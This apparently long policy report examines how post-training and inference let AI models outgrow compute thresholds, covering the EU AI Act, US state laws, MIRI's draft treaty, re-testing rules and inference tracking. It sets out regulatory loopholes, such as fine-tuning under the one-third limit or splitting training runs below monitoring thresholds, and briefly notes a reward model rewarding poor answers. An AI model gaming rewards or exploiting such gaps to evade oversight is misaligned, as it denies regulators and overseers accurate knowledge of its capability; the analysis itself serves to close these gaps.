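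Neither trend is specific to generated training data, because developers also have reason to build small models and cut costs for their customers. A falling price for last year's performance does not guarantee cheap data for next year's model, because amplification requires better results than the current model can usually achieve. Ruiloba Portilla calls this evidence circumstantial but still finds Ord's argument about training harder to dismiss than his argument about deployment. The evidence shows that a developer could afford to try the method, and DeepSeek's results show that at least the distillation step works.

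### What would reveal the cycle, and what could stop it

The most direct test would compare successive models at a small, fixed inference budget, with all of them starting from the same pre-training run or from runs of equal size. For AlphaGo Zero, the equivalent is the rating of the network without search. If each language model beats its predecessor over several rounds without writing more tokens, the improvement must be in its parameters. To show that the improvement comes from amplification, an evaluator would also need to know which model generated the training data and how much inference compute it used. Scores that rise as answers get longer would be weaker evidence, since reinforcement learning alone can increase both.

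A developer could provide most of this information by reporting how many tokens it generated for training, what share it kept, and which models it used to generate them. Ord recommends that companies disclose the current capabilities of their internal models and their immediate plans for improving them.

The main technical obstacle is checking the results. A reward model that scores writing or helpfulness can give high scores to poor answers. In one of DeepSeek's experiments, the reward kept rising while the trained model's performance on programming contests fell. The company therefore used that kind of reward only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round. It also left mathematical proofs out of the training data because they were too hard to check. Proof languages such as Lean now offer a way around that problem for mathematics, but not for most other work. When checking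 misses an error, the next model learns it as if it were correct.

The successor's size could be another limit. Ord warns that each round of distillation might need a model with many more parameters, in which case training compute would rise quickly after all. Ruiloba Portilla cites research by Huang and colleagues, who found that models below a critical size cannot learn rare and complex tasks, however much data they train on, because common tasks take up their capacity. If this holds for amplified reasoning, a developer could not keep shrinking its models and expect each one to learn harder skills.

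Time also limits reinforcement learning. Harder problems require longer answers, and the R1-Zero run suggests that a few very long answers can leave hundreds of chips idle. Tasks that take hours to test, such as large software projects, slow each round further. More chips let a developer work on more problems at once but do little to reduce the time the longest one takes.

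## Setting thresholds and dates for re-testing

A compute threshold consists of a number and a rule for what to count. Two laws with the same number can treat the same model differently if only one counts the compute used to generate training data or the compute another company uses for fine-tuning. The rule also determines how much a regulator will see of the capability added after pre-training.

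### What the EU AI Act counts

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A lower figure of 10²³ FLOP helps identify general-purpose models, whose developers have lighter duties, mostly documentation.

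Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities toward the total.

| Computation | Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
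| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merges or builds on | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training a separate reward model | No |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. This rule captures most of the hidden compute behind generated data. The main exception is distillation. A company that privately generates reasoning examples with a stronger model must count the compute used to generate them, but not the compute used to train the stronger model. If someone else has already published the examples, the company doesn't have to count the compute used to generate them either.

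Developers may estimate the total from the model's size and data or from their hardware. The hardware formula is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the rated speed of each chip and U the share of that speed the chips achieve. The Commission accepts a 30% error. Reinforcement learning can easily exceed that margin if a developer assumes that chips work as efficiently as in pre-training, an assumption that would overstate the compute of DeepSeek's R1-Zero run by a factor of 10 to 20.

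Training done after a model's release still adds to its compute total, because the European Commission treats everything the original developer does after the start of the large pre-training run as work on the same model. A developer whose model starts below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP must therefore keep track of later training and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the total has passed or will pass that threshold.

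The presumption can also be wrong in either direction, and the Act allows for both errors. If a model is above the threshold, its developer can argue that it does not match the most advanced models. The Commission encourages these developers to describe the tools and context length they expect the model to use, so that the assessment can include some gains from deployment. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. This is the Act's main protection against a model below the threshold that post-training has made very capable, but it works only if someone notices the model.

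### Changes in 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force in July and postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems. It left the rules for general-purpose models on their original schedule, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

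LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the AI Act's compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, based on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Work on the criteria for systemic risk was a lower priority. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

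Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission says this definition does not refer to a fixed level. A threshold meant to identify the leading models should rise as training runs grow, but one meant to catch every model that can do a particular dangerous task should fall, because better algorithms and post-training let developers reach that level with less compute. Raising the EU threshold would shorten the list of regulated models, but it would also leave unexamined more models that could become dangerous with cheap enhancements.

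### The one-third rule for outside modifiers

The European Commission treats a company that fine-tunes someone else's model as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* says companies will become providers this way only in "exceptional circumstances", so most developers can adapt models without taking on a provider's duties.

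The limit is relative because fine-tuning a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute. If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the limit becomes a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model already classed as posing systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

DeepSeek-R1 shows how much a modification can achieve below the limit. The rule did not apply to DeepSeek, which modified its own model, but it would have applied to an outside company that trained DeepSeek-V3-Base in the same way. The limit would have been a third of the base model's pre-training compute, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Estimated from token counts, the reinforcement-learning run for R1-Zero used 6 × 10²¹ to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is 85 to 180 times less. Even measured by chip time, all the work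 on R1 came to 5.3% of V3's training. The outside company would have had a model that scored roughly twice as high on competition mathematics as DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, without becoming a provider.

The Commission set the limit high because, it argues, the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the limit will change systemic risk. This implies that the original developer should anticipate smaller modifications in its risk assessment. That division of work is sensible for a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, but not for a model such as V3, whose pre-training took about a third of that amount. Unless the Commission designates V3 as a model with systemic risk, neither its developer nor the company that fine-tunes it has a duty to assess systemic risk.

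There may be another gap close to the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is over the threshold, but the second company is not a provider under the indicative test because it added only 22% of the original compute, which is less than a third. The first company did not do the training that took the model past the threshold. The European Commission says it will still assess cases individually, and it expects more modifications to exceed a third as they use more compute. A test based on the change in measured capability would deal with both problems, but it would cost small companies more than a calculation.

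### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The statute's definition does not mention synthetic data generation. The strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

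SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries partly address Ord's concern that a company could greatly improve its internal models before outsiders knew.

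New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same figure of 10²⁶ operations. The bill passed by the legislature in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law. The distillation clause addressed the capability that a distilled model can inherit from a much larger training run, but its $5 million limit was high compared with the roughly $294,000, at rental prices, that all the post-training for R1 cost.

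### The thresholds in MIRI's draft treaty

The treaty that MIRI's technical governance team drafted in November 2025 has much lower limits, because it is meant to prevent superintelligence and not only to select models for examination. Scher and colleagues propose three thresholds:

| Threshold | What it covers | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Any training run | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
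| 10²³ FLOP | Post-training | Prohibition above this amount |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Any training run | Prohibition above this amount |

"Training run" covers every process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and repeated self-play. The draft also counts any training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training. Without that rule, a developer could take an old model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, continue its pre-training with another 9 × 10²³ FLOP and claim to have stayed within the main limit. Parties must report the actual number of operations or the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so that they can't lower the count by changing the number format used in the calculations.

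For a monitored run, the developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing and check that it used only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if its capabilities looked worrying. It could also allow exceptions, such as for medical technology or self-driving cars.

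MIRI gives several reasons for setting the limit this low. No one knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher, and existing scaling laws can't predict the amount because they assume fixed algorithms and data. Leading models already seem close to some dangerous capabilities. MIRI also expected one or two years to pass before any treaty took effect. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, as MIRI assumes, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then achieve what took 3 × 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the time of writing. MIRI hopes that the unacceptable level lies above today's best models, but puts the limit below them as a precaution.

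The size of unmonitored chip clusters also affected the choice. The draft permits up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips without monitoring. According to Scher and colleagues, these could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ FLOP, the main limit, in two years. At the same speed, they would reach the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days. The time needed therefore helps protect the main limit but largely fails to protect the post-training limit. A run like R1-Zero's would take longer than its FLOP total suggests, since DeepSeek's 101,000 GPU-hours would take 16 similar chips about nine months.

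Some estimates of R1-Zero's compute are above the draft's monitoring threshold and others are below it. A party could therefore repeat one of the best-known gains from reinforcement learning with inspectors present, or perhaps without reporting it. The prohibition applies to each run, and the definitions do not say whether successive runs on the same model count together. Negotiators would have to add a rule that they do, because otherwise a party could do ten runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or nearly 10²³ FLOP of post-training, without reporting them.

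The draft does little to limit gains from inference. It restricts research on the methods used to create frontier models, including post-training methods, but not methods that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. By that definition, many improvements to scaffolds and search would also be unrestricted. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an innovation that made much better use of inference or fine-tuning would pose a major risk to the agreement, and that "there could be little warning". Steady progress in algorithms would at least show that the limits were becoming too high.

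The treaty proposal offers two responses to capability gains from inference. The first is to adopt the treaty soon, which would freeze training before any model could cause a catastrophe through inference alone. The proposal acknowledges that if such a model already existed, governments would also need more invasive controls on inference. The second is a procedure for changing thresholds quickly. The head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. Lower training thresholds would not affect existing models, so this procedure does little about a sudden improvement in inference.

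### Working out a safety margin

A regulator who knows roughly how much compute a plain model would need for some dangerous capability can set a threshold below that figure to allow for later enhancements. In orders of magnitude, the calculation is

log₁₀ T = log₁₀ C − g − r × b

Here T is the threshold, and C is the training compute at which a plain model is expected to have the capability. The allowance for post-training is g, the base-10 logarithm of its compute-equivalent gain. The allowance for inference is r × b, where r is the exchange rate and b is the number of orders of magnitude by which users can increase the inference budget before the plateau.

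Suppose a plain model would need 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute to reach a given capability. Reasoning training is equivalent to about ten times more training compute, so g is 1. Users can then increase the reasoning model's normal inference budget tenfold before performance plateaus. At an exchange rate of 0.7, that increase is equivalent to another 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute. The threshold is 26 − 1 − 0.7 = 24.3 in orders of magnitude, or about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

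A regulator can easily count longer answers twice in this calculation. Epoch AI's central estimate of 10 for reasoning models compares a plain model's short answers with a reasoning model's long ones, and about half of the gain in orders of magnitude came from the longer reasoning. Suppose the plain model writes 1,000 tokens, the reasoning model normally writes 10,000 and the plateau is at 100,000. The regulator can keep the full gain of 10 and count only the increase from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, which gives the margin of 1.7 above. It can also correctly count only the half of the gain that came from training and the whole increase from 1,000 tokens, which gives 0.5 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.9. Adding the full gain to the whole increase gives 2.4 and lowers the threshold to 4 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of the figure from the first method.

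The starting figure can cause the same mistake. If evaluators first saw the dangerous capability in a reasoning model with a good scaffold, that model's training compute already reflects the gains from both. The regulator should then subtract only the gains expected from better post-training, better scaffolds or larger inference budgets than the evaluators used.

The result is very uncertain even without double counting. The next table combines Epoch AI's range for the gain from reasoning with the range of exchange rates from earlier research. The budget increases are assumptions.

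| Estimate | Post-training gain | Useful increase in budget | Exchange rate | Margin, orders of magnitude | Threshold if a plain model needs 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 10 times | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Central | 10 | 10 times | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| High | 100 | 100 times | 1.0 | 4.0 | 10²² FLOP |

The thresholds differ by a factor of more than 3,000. The lowest would apply to a model trained on 16 chips for a week, which is far too little compute to justify expensive safety tests for every model above it. A regulator can deal with the uncertainty by setting two thresholds, requiring a short report above the lower one and full testing above the higher one. The report would list the model's post-training, intended tools and maximum inference budget, and the regulator could require full testing of any model whose report suggested a large gain in capability.

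The margin also shrinks with time. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a capability to a third each year, the regulator has to lower the threshold by another 0.48 orders of magnitude annually. After two years the central threshold would be about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. A threshold written into law therefore needs a review date or a body with the power to change it. The regulator should also check whether the rate of progress already includes better post-training, because if it does, some of g would be counted twice.

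### Arguments over keeping thresholds

Sara Hooker argued against relying on compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She wrote that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, because better data, fine-tuning and inference techniques let small models overtake larger ones. A fixed threshold will therefore miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones. If governments use thresholds anyway, she recommends adjusting them as the field changes and combining compute with other measures of risk.

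The range of safety margins above supports her doubts about any particular number. It is a weaker objection to Heim and Koessler's case for using thresholds as a first filter, because later tests can correct a wrong guess about a model above the threshold. Models below the threshold get no such tests, so Heim and Koessler's argument holds only if there is another way to bring those models under review, such as the EU's power of designation or the short report described above.

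*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines how developers could exploit the rules through fine-tuning, reusing existing models, expanding smaller models into larger ones, and using unusually large inference budgets. All four can preserve or raise capability while reducing the training compute that a developer reports. The EU guidelines have since closed much of the reuse loophole by requiring developers who build on existing weights to count the compute used to train them. Outside companies can still exploit fine-tuning if they stay below the one-third limit, and any developer can still exploit inference.

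Another proposal is to regulate developers instead of models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), suggesting that duties could depend on how much a company spends on AI research and development. A covered company could not avoid these duties by moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning or inference, and the duties could include models it uses only internally. However, the approach would miss a small company that fine-tunes an openly released model, or a criminal group that builds a scaffold for one. California's law combines the two approaches, applying its strictest duties only to developers with both a large model and high revenue. A regulator worried about post-training that uses little compute would do better to let either condition trigger an examination.

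Capability tests avoid the problems of using compute as a proxy, but their results also lose value over time. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Piochi raised the problem of evaluations that go stale. A test shows what evaluators could get one version of a model to do with the scaffolds and budgets available at the time. The larger the later gains in capability, the sooner a reassuring result stops describing what users can do with the model. A regulator can use thresholds to decide which models to test, but it also needs rules for repeating the tests.

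### A procedure for testing and re-testing

The AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to assess systemic risk continuously. The European Commission suggests combining ongoing checks with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions, but leaves the details open. The evidence on scaffolds and inference budgets suggests a more specific procedure:

1. Test the model at three or more inference budgets, each about ten times the last. Continue until results level off or the cost exceeds what a serious attacker would pay.
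2. Use several scaffolds at each budget, including the one in the developer's own product and a strong one from outside the company.
3. Record results for each dangerous task separately.
4. State the model version, scaffolds, largest budget and date with the result, and treat the result as unproven outside those conditions.
5. Repeat the tests after any of the changes below, or on a fixed date if none occurs sooner.

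A rule that requires re-testing once further training reaches a set share of the original training compute would need a very low threshold. Judging by token counts, even a 1% threshold would not have required re-testing after R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. It is safer to require new tests after every reinforcement-learning run intended to improve general capability, and after fine-tuning on a stronger model's outputs.

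Evaluators should repeat the tests when a product gains a new scaffold or tool, such as long-term memory, the ability to run code or a better way of preserving its reasoning. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings, without any new training.

A model should be tested again when users can spend ten times as many tokens on one task, or when running costs fall enough that the same money buys ten times as many tokens. AISI's agents solved about 8% of cybersecurity tasks only when their budgets rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tenfold increase is a cautious but reasonable trigger.

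Evaluators should re-test a model if outside researchers or attackers get substantially more out of it than the earlier tests did, because this means those tests missed something. A large gain in a similar model is also a reason to re-test, because the same technique will often transfer.

The fixed date depends on how far the model was from the level of concern. Suppose the evaluators judge that a compute-equivalent gain of m would take it to that level, and that post-training techniques improve by a factor of r each year. The time available in years is

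t = log m / log r

If a model has a margin of 3 and progress is threefold a year, as Anthropic informally estimates, the model could reach the level in a year. If progress were tenfold a year, it would take less than six months. Because the rate is so uncertain, six months is a reasonable starting interval for re-testing a model with a margin of about 3. A model much closer to the level needs continuous monitoring or stronger precautions immediately.

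Re-testing protects the public only if someone can act on the result. A company that serves a model from its own computers can reduce the inference budget, remove a tool or withdraw the model. Once it releases the weights, it cannot do any of this to copies other people hold. Evaluators should therefore test an open-weight model before release, using more inference compute and more fine-tuning than they would for a closed model, and require a larger margin below the threshold.

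Developers can also test a model before training ends. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before a frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Reinforcement learning suits such checkpoints because the developer can stop the run, test the current version and resume. R1-Zero made its whole gain in mathematics during its reinforcement-learning run, so a review only at the end would have come after that gain.

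The rule would need a clear definition of a frontier run that considers the base model's capability as well as the compute used for reinforcement learning. Otherwise, an efficient run on a strong base model could avoid review. The regulator would have to decide how often to require a new safety case, for example after each doubling of reinforcement-learning compute or after a set rise in test scores. Outside evaluators should be able to test the paused model, because the developer has a strong commercial reason to resume training. The safety case should also state the largest inference budget and the scaffolds it assumes, so that a larger budget or more capable scaffolds would require a new argument even if the model's parameters haven't changed.

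## Deciding which deployment-side quantities to track

To re-test models at the right time, a regulator has to know which versions are running and how much compute people can use on a task. Training-compute reports do not contain this information. The companies that run the models hold most of it, but collecting it costs money and can expose users' private information and companies' trade secrets. An agreement should therefore demand only the data its purpose requires.

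### What different agreements need

If an agreement bans new training above a certain size but lets people keep using existing models, its inspectors need to know where the chips are and that chips declared for inference are not secretly training. They can check this without knowing what anyone asks a model. Scher and colleagues designed MIRI's draft treaty on this principle. Inspectors would begin with continuous physical access to the chips. The parties would also develop tamper-resistant chip features, which would allow more uses with fewer inspections.

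To enforce a limit on dangerous capabilities, inspectors also need to know which models are running, with what tools and with what inference budgets, because a model can be harmless at its usual budget and dangerous at 100 times that budget. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, lists several such rules. A developer might have to test its models regularly, filter their inputs and outputs, or stop large-scale deployment of a model while its risks remain unmanageable. To check compliance with any of these rules, inspectors first have to identify the models, data and code that the chips used.

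An agreement to limit automated AI research has to account for the number of agents doing it. One agent running experiments adds little to a laboratory's output, but tens of thousands might add a great deal. Inspectors need to know the total volume of inference because it sets how many agents can work at once. They also need to know how much of that volume the company uses for its own research, since the same chips could be serving customers.

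### The candidate quantities

| Quantity | What it reveals | Who holds the data | Cost in privacy and secrecy | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | The most computation an owner could do | Chip makers, cloud companies, owners | Low for users; exposes the size of company and state facilities | A training ban |
| Total inference FLOP or tokens | The scale of use | Whoever runs the chips | Low for users; exposes demand and sometimes model size | A limit on automated research |
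| Budget per task | Use beyond the range that evaluators tested | The company serving the model, or the builder of the scaffold | Moderate; exposes how customers work | A capability limit |
| Identity of the model | Whether the running version is one that evaluators tested | The company serving the model | Low for users; can expose unreleased models | A capability limit |
| Internal use | Research and deployment that the public cannot see | The AI company alone | Low for the public; very high for the company | A limit on automated research |
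| Customer identity | Who is responsible for a use | Cloud and AI companies | High for users | A capability limit |

Chips are the easiest of these to count from outside. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing a chip's owner does not always reveal its location, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers facilities with only 15% of the chips.

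New chips are easier to track because few companies make them, while existing chips at small sites are harder to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. A site with 100 H100s would hold about six times the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft, but it would be about a hundredth of the size that satellites reliably detect.

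Companies already count tokens because they bill customers for them. A government could ask for monthly totals without seeing any prompts. The totals would mean little without the size of the model, which sets the computation per token. But a company that reports both FLOP and tokens for one model reveals the model's number of active parameters, which is roughly the FLOP divided by twice the tokens. Companies usually keep that number secret. They could instead report the FLOP summed over all their models, or give the separate figures only to an inspector bound by confidentiality.

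Budget per task is harder to record because the company serving the model sees only individual requests. A scaffold can divide one task among thousands of requests, and a user can divide it among several accounts or companies. Rate limits help only a little. Ansari notes that Anthropic lets customers in its highest standard tier send up to 10 million input tokens a minute. At that rate, a customer could send 100 million tokens in ten minutes. A much lower limit would slow such a user, but it would also obstruct large ordinary customers.

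Tracking models by identity works best while only a few companies can run the most capable ones. That period is short. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 finding that open models lag the best closed models by four months. Once someone releases comparable weights, a register of the models that major companies serve no longer covers everyone who has the capability.

Inspectors cannot learn about internal use by testing public products. Baker and colleagues' examples of such use are large private deployments for disinformation, cyberattacks or unsafe research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, public benchmarks also cannot show how much AI systems speed up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

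### Identifying customers

Banks must check who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have proposed similar "know your customer" rules for companies that rent out computing power for advanced AI development. Ansari considers how far such rules could extend to inference. Renting a training cluster involves a large contract with an identifiable customer, whereas software may send a model thousands of small requests an hour.

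The major services link each request to an account, but an authenticated account is weaker evidence than a verified legal identity. Their records also expire. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets some customers opt out of retention. Google's standard period is 90 days, with 60 days for certain advanced models. An investigator who learns of an attack four months after it happens may find no record of the requests.

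Keeping prompt logs for longer would help investigators but put other users' privacy at greater risk. Ansari compares monitoring individual queries to communications surveillance, and notes that it is unclear whether existing privacy law would permit monitoring as detailed as enforcement requires. People tell models about their health, their employers and their legal troubles, so a log of prompts reveals far more than a bank's record of a payment.

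One compromise would be to verify identity only above a high volume of use. AISI paid about $10 for an average run of 50 million tokens in its cybersecurity tests, so a threshold of 100 million tokens a month would correspond to about $20 of similar use and would catch many ordinary programmers. A threshold high enough to avoid checking them would also miss an attacker who needs only one long run. Checks would be better targeted if they also depended on the model and the kind of access, such as whether a customer wants cybersecurity abilities that the company normally blocks.

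### One large task or a hundred thousand

The difference between a single use and mass use is easiest to see with numbers. Take a model with 10¹¹ active parameters that writes 10,000 tokens on a task. It uses

2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁴ = 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

Now suppose a user raises the budget by a factor of 10,000. The task then takes 100 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its rated speed, so 16 of them could finish in about 21 minutes. Chips usually run far below that speed when they generate text, and at 5% of it the task would take about seven hours. The user would also have to divide the work among many parallel attempts, because a single chain of reasoning at 50 tokens per second would take 23 days.

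The next table shows how the total grows with the number of such tasks. Its last column assumes a company that runs 10,000 H100s at 10% of their rated speed.

| Tasks | Total FLOP | Time on 16 H100s at full rate | Time on 10,000 H100s at 10% of full rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 21 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 100 | 2 × 10²¹ | 35 hours | 33 minutes |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10²³ | 145 days | 2.3 days |
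| 100,000 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 years | 23 days |

A hundred thousand of these tasks use as much computation as a large training run, about 60% of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. Running them on a few chips would take too long, and a company that ran them for a customer would see the effect in its monthly totals.

A single task would be too small to detect in the same totals. The company in the table performs about 9 × 10²² FLOP a day, and one task uses about 0.02% of that. If the company's reports are accurate to within 1%, more than 40 such tasks a day could fall within the error. Baker and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their proposals, which cover the use of thousands of chips for several months. They say it is not clear that a frontier model has to run at scale to be dangerous.

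The user might not need a monitored company. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, and their draft would leave a group of chips that size unmonitored. Anyone with the weights of a suitable model could run the task on those chips. Governments worried about a single attack therefore get more protection from controlling who can obtain a dangerous model than from measuring how much inference takes place.

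### Counting research agents

Automated research is closer to the mass-use case. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its own research Claude carries out. According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. Anthropic also judged that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

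The number of agents that a stock of chips can support is roughly

agents = R / (2N × s)

where R is the FLOP per second that the chips actually deliver, N the number of active parameters and s the tokens per second for each agent. With 10¹¹ active parameters and 50 tokens per second, one agent needs 10¹³ FLOP per second, and 30,000 agents need 3 × 10¹⁷. That is 300 H100s at their full rate or 3,000 at 10% of it.

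This is only an illustration, because it does not use Anthropic's actual model size or speed. A larger model or agents that read long files would need more chips, while agents that spend much of their time waiting for experiments would need fewer. Still, the result suggests that a very large automated workforce might run on only a few thousand chips. Baker and colleagues put the scale of frontier development in early 2025 at roughly hundreds of thousands of chips.

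A cap on a company's total inference would do little to limit its research if research used only a small share of its chips. If the company had 300,000 chips and used 3,000 for research agents, it could double the number of agents by moving another 1% of its chips from customers to research. Limiting research would require a separate cap on internal use, which makes internal use the more important quantity to track. FLOP would also be a better unit than agents, since a company could stay within a limit of 30,000 agents and still do more research by running each one faster.

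Anthropic's figures show that a company can produce such data. It measured how much of the computing power for its AI research went to safety, and found that the share was about 6% in a sample week in July. For research carried out by AI, the share was about 12%. Soni notes that when work helped safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work. If an agreement limited only capability research, companies would have a strong reason to classify doubtful cases as safety work.

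Anthropic also has detailed records of what the agents do. Mint reports that a monitor checks every action before an agent takes it, and that the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. With 30,000 agents, that is roughly one decision per agent every 80 seconds. Sharing the full records would reveal much of Anthropic's research, but sharing monthly counts of decisions and FLOP would reveal far less.

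An outsider would have to check those counts, since Anthropic chose the method and used its own internal documents to rate Claude's contribution. The agent count also covers only the most-used platform. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to its employees'. The evaluators could compare the published totals with the underlying records without taking the records away. A limit on automated research would require the same access at every company it covered.

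### How ready the tools are

Ansari's survey of ways to govern inference is the broadest, covering 20 mechanisms. Six monitor use, seven help verify that the monitoring is truthful, and seven restrict what a model or customer can do. He rates each by how soon it could be in use.

| Readiness | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 15 | Token counts, account identity, rate limits, suspension of a customer |
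| Two to three years | 2 | Confirmation from secure hardware of which model ran |
| Five to ten years | 2 | Cryptographic proof that a given model produced an answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Energy use per request |

"Currently deployable" means that a major company already has the underlying technology in commercial use, not that a regulator could trust the result. Reports of capability tests get this rating even though developers write them and no one independently confirms them. One of the products behind their rating was OpenAI's Evals platform, which OpenAI had scheduled for shutdown in November 2026. Location monitoring also gets this rating, but it records the region to which a service sent a request, not the location of the chip that answered it.

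Ansari based the ratings on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and asked a second person to rate seven of the mechanisms independently. The two agreed exactly on five. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without partial credit, it was 0.53. Seven cases are too few for either figure to be reliable. In both disagreements the second rater was one step more cautious. Ansari kept his own ratings, but using the second rater's would have reduced the number of deployable mechanisms from 15 to 13.

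He then judged how well each mechanism would work against 12 kinds of adversary, defined by their resources and by whether they develop, deploy, use or fine-tune the model. He rated 13 of the 20 mechanisms adequate against an ordinary user with few resources. None was adequate against a state that deploys a model itself, though three gave partial protection. The second rater checked only the readiness ratings, so these 240 judgements come from one person.

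The finding about states is still convincing because it depends little on the scoring. Most of the mechanisms work through a company that serves the model, and a state can run a model on its own chips without one. If anything, the scores are generous to the mechanisms. Ansari gives rate limits partial credit against a state, reasoning that it would still need a commercial platform to reach commercial scale, but a government that wanted to automate research or attack a rival would not need such a platform.

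His survey is therefore more useful for a national law than for a treaty between rivals. A national regulator could require token counts and account records from companies within its jurisdiction fairly soon, but parties to a treaty would need evidence from the chips themselves. The survey also doesn't cover how to tell inference from training, which is the basic task under a training ban. The mechanism he calls workload classification only sorts inference requests by type.

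### Whether to track inference at all

Some of the effects that Ord describes in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* make tracking less urgent. For example, Dario Amodei estimates that a company could run millions of copies of a new model, but if each task took 100 times as much inference, it could run only tens of thousands. The first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers, which would give governments time to study them before they spread. Stolen weights would also be worth less, because the thief would have to pay for the inference.

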